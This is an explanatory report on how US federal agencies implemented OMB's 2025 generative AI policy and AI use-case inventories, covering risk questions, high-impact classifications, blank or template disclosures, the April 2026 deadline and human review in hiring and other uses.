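In M-25-21, its April 2025 memorandum titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB gave agencies 270 days to write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI, with "adequate safeguards and oversight mechanisms". The National Law Review gives the due date as December 29, 2025. GAO describes the policy as a requirement, but OMB wrote that agencies "should" develop one and used "must" for many other tasks in the memorandum.

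The Department of Energy approved its policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on the due date. Under the policy, employees bear ultimate responsibility for any AI output they rely on. They must check its facts and whether it fits the context, taking more care where the stakes are higher. They may not enter personal or proprietary information into a tool approved only for open data, and they must label direct AI output that has a legal or binding effect. The department gave itself six months to set the details of mandatory training.

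The Department of Energy also requires its chief AI officer to approve every high-impact use before deployment, even if the department has already approved the tool for another use. This matters for chatbots because an employee could use the same product to edit an email or assess an application.

The Department of the Interior (2026) put more emphasis on speed. Its policy refers staff to federal guidance on false output, misuse, bias and lack of traceability, but also suggests "exploring reward mechanisms to incentivize responsible risk acceptance". The General Services Administration's AI strategy (GSA, 2025) makes a general chatbot for every employee the lowest of three tiers. Staff can use it to draft documents, summarize meeting notes and write first-draft code. The strategy reserves "heightened oversight" for high-impact and rights-sensitive applications.

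### Which entries had to answer risk questions

Under OMB's 2024 instructions, agencies had to answer the inventory's risk questions only for uses they had labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting.

For 2025, OMB narrowed the group further. An agency had to work through four steps:

1. If the tool was an off-the-shelf product for a common task and the use was not high-impact, the agency could report it in the commercial product file, which has no questions about data or oversight.
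2. For an individual entry, the agency described the tool's purpose, benefits and outputs. Once the use reached the pilot stage, it also had to report how it obtained the tool and whether the use involved personal information.
3. The agency decided whether the use was high-impact. OMB presumes that some categories are, including medical devices and decisions about federal employment. An agency that ruled out a presumed use had to give a written reason.
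4. If the use was both high-impact and fully deployed, the agency answered nine risk questions. They covered testing, an impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, appeals, and feedback from users and the public.

An internal chatbot or coding assistant would rarely reach the fourth step. HHS, which had by far the most generative AI uses in GAO's 2024 count, listed nearly 450 AI uses of all kinds in 2025. Only two were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, and both were in pre-deployment, so HHS did not have to answer the nine questions for any entry.

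OMB also dropped several questions from the 2024 form. Das and colleagues list the changes, which include the loss of questions on:

- whether the AI could make a decision or take an action with a significant effect on rights or safety without direct human involvement;
- how the agency told people that they were dealing with AI;
- whether the AI significantly influenced decisions that could harm particular people or groups;
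- what the agency had done to find and reduce differences in performance between demographic groups;
- whether people could opt out and deal with a human instead;
- whether documentation of the system was available for review.

In 2024, more than 60% of answers to the question about whether the AI could act without human involvement were "no", which was fairly reassuring, but only 17.2% of entries reported complete documentation. For the 2025 form, OMB added questions about operator training and fail-safes, which cover some information the public did not have before. But the form no longer asks directly whether a person is involved before the AI's output takes effect.

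### A coding assistant and an essay scorer

Customs and Border Protection's coding assistant was one of GAO's examples of generative AI in 2024. The agency's 2025 inventory listed a source code development tool, apparently the same one, as "pre-deployment" and "not high-impact". Because of that stage and label, the agency did not have to report whether the tool handled personal information, how anyone had tested it or who would check the code. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the agency retired the tool in July 2026 without giving a start date.

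A generative tool at HHS could affect people far more directly. The Health Resources and Services Administration plans to use Scholarship Insight to review application essays for the National Health Service Corps and Nurse Corps scholarships. The AI would "do the first cut at scoring", according to the entry that FedScoop quoted. In 2024 HHS classified the tool as requiring extra safeguards. In 2025 it listed the tool as not high-impact and still in pre-deployment, and either was enough to avoid the risk questions. "First cut" suggests that people will also score the essays, but HHS did not have to say who, or whether they would read every essay.

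Scholarship Insight and the coding assistant therefore owed the public the same limited account in 2025, despite the difference in what could go wrong.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave a fuller account of Real-Time Language Translation Services, a high-impact tool it developed with Microsoft Azure and uses in immigration interviews. FedScoop does not report whether the agency labeled the tool generative AI. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the July 2026 entry "what a good disclosure looks like" because it named the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. But the entry also gave a start date of June 2025, which means staff had been using the tool for months when the agency listed it as pre-deployment in January 2026.

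Descriptions of human review can be very brief. In 2024, VA compared its radiology tool Nediser to "a Radiology resident who provides draft reports" for a senior radiologist to check. Das and colleagues found that by 2025 VA had replaced this comparison with a statement that the tool "always requires human in the loop". The newer wording doesn't identify the human or the expertise they need.

### Blank and template answers

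The November 2026 study by Das and colleagues is the best evidence on how agencies answered the risk questions. Its figures cover all AI, not just generative AI, and much of the high-impact group consists of tools such as medical devices and facial recognition.

Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 (44.9%) of the deployed high-impact entries in the 2025 file. VA filed 94 of the 102. Agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of the deployed high-impact entries, most of them from Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. The Justice Department answered that training was in progress for all of its entries, and VA left the training question blank for all of its entries.

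Without VA's 94 entries, the share with no answer on potential impacts falls to about 6%, so VA accounted for almost all of the missing answers. The share with established training rises only to about 31%, which is still low for tools that agencies were already using.

Some completed answers contained little information. For a résumé-screening tool already in use, Homeland Security wrote that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment". In many of its entries, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by citing its general AI governance practices.

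VA also removed details it had published before. In 2024 it listed the kinds of patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including diagnoses, medications and laboratory results, and named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as factors in the model. In 2025 it left all of these answers blank. Homeland Security's inventory already had gaps in 2024, when 63% of its entries did not indicate whether they used personal information, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. Most of those entries were for new or retired projects.

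Agencies could also avoid the questions by changing a use's label. Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that were labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, agencies labeled 228 of these high-impact and moved the other 44 out of the top category. They listed 16 of the 44 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, a label that required a reason. They labeled the other 28 "not high-impact", which required no reason, and gave no explanation for 18.

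Even the required reasons were often generic. In 2025, agencies gave 110 entries the "presumed but not" label and justified 109 of them, but used only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its exemptions, saying that the tool's output was not "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects. One of the 32 was LexisNexis Accurint, which the department had called rights-impacting in 2024. The department described the tool's outputs identically in both years.

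### The "principal basis" dispute

The Justice Department's sentence repeats OMB's test for high-impact AI, which concerns decisions and actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB notes that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without meeting this test, and that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analyzed the 2025 inventory, told FedScoop that the definition of high-impact AI was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argued that it makes little technical sense, because high-impact AI usually informs a person rather than acting alone. She said it "can be really hard to tell" whether such a tool is a principal basis for the person's decision. She thought it would be much easier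 to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. The current wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

Homeland Security decided that ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, was not high-impact because its outputs were "limited to normalized address data" and were not a principal basis for decisions. Varoon Mathur, a former senior AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the classification was "jarring to see".

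NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that every NASA use had gone through an impact assessment. The agency had first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, "but after thorough assessment they did not meet the criteria". Its inventory now has one high-impact use. A low count can result from careful review, and NASA's is plausible because most of its AI is still in research. But outsiders cannot check the assessments from the inventory.

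The administration argues for lighter rules on the grounds that excessive process has kept useful tools from federal employees. Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in the announcement of the new policies (White House, 2025). OMB argued in M-25-21 that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk and that agencies should impose only the requirements needed for trustworthy use.

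Agencies told GAO about policy obstacles that support part of this argument, but the examples were rules on cybersecurity, privacy and procurement. The extra safeguards for high-impact uses do not apply to most office chatbots, so narrowing the high-impact category would do little to speed up their deployment.

The Biden administration's labels also depended on whether an output was a principal basis for a decision, so Friedler's objection applies to both the Biden and Trump systems. High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with about 16% for the two earlier labels, but that drop could also come from NASA and other agencies adding hundreds of lower-risk entries.

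### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum risk management practices for high-impact uses or stop using the tools. A chief AI officer could exempt limited pilots by certifying them and could also waive individual requirements. The Biden administration had set a similar deadline of December 1, 2024, with extensions of up to a year. FedScoop reported that OMB had approved five extensions for Homeland Security.

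FedScoop checked on 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its updated inventory showed that monitoring plans were unfinished and no independent review had taken place. Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updates.

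In its later inventory, VA filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, so it no longer had to fill in the fields for them. Those 94 uses match the 94 blanks Das and colleagues counted for VA, so their 44.9% figure describes the consolidated file, not VA's later inventory. The update fixed the most obvious gap, but a completed field does not prove that a safeguard works.

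The clearest generative AI case was at Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Energy had listed the laboratory's Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI assistants, as deployed high-impact uses. In April, just as the requirements for high-impact uses took effect, Energy relabeled both as not high-impact, so neither had to meet those requirements. The new label may well be correct for routine office work, but Energy did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

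Los Alamos National Laboratory has a document search tool that helps staff find lessons from past work. The Department of Energy listed the tool as not high-impact but still answered the risk questions about it, and disclosed that the department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review.

Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. It had filled in most of the risk answers for its more than 50 high-impact uses, which were at various stages. But FedScoop found that the department had also deleted some answers. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased the tool's earlier risk answers. The Transportation Security Administration, also without explanation, removed the entry for AskTSA, an assistant that had sorted queries and summarized customers' concerns since December 2024.

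The Transportation Security Administration raised the classification of its screening tool, "Answer Engine," to high-impact. It provided information about the tool's safeguards but marked an appeal process as not applicable. Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or prevented from traveling.

### Hiring, and who does the reviewing

In August 2026, OPM advised agencies that several uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that AI used for federal employment decisions is high-impact, but OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had been applying the label to any use in hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI-assisted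 work, the official's review justifies the decision, and the AI's output is generally not the principal basis for it.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but called the ruling on applicant evaluation the memo's "most striking example" of a worrying approach. AI could summarize and recommend candidates, greatly affecting who gets hired, without agencies having to test it or assess its impact. A month earlier, Immigration and Customs Enforcement had retired a résumé-screening tool that it did classify as high-impact.

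OPM's argument is reasonable if officials review the applications independently. An official who reads only the AI's summaries of hundreds of applications is much less able to disagree with it. Under OPM's approach, the exemption depends on the quality of human review, but an agency that uses it does not have to report how that review works.

Staff cuts could make such reviews harder. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said at a conference in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026). He said AI tools would have to do the work and report back to staff.

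Rojas said that AI agents should have minimal privileges, and that an agency should let them run without a person only if it has a strong risk management framework, has analyzed its networks and monitors them continuously. These remarks were one official's view of IT work, not a department policy on decisions about the public. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop and argued that people remain responsible for the consequences of the tools they hand over.
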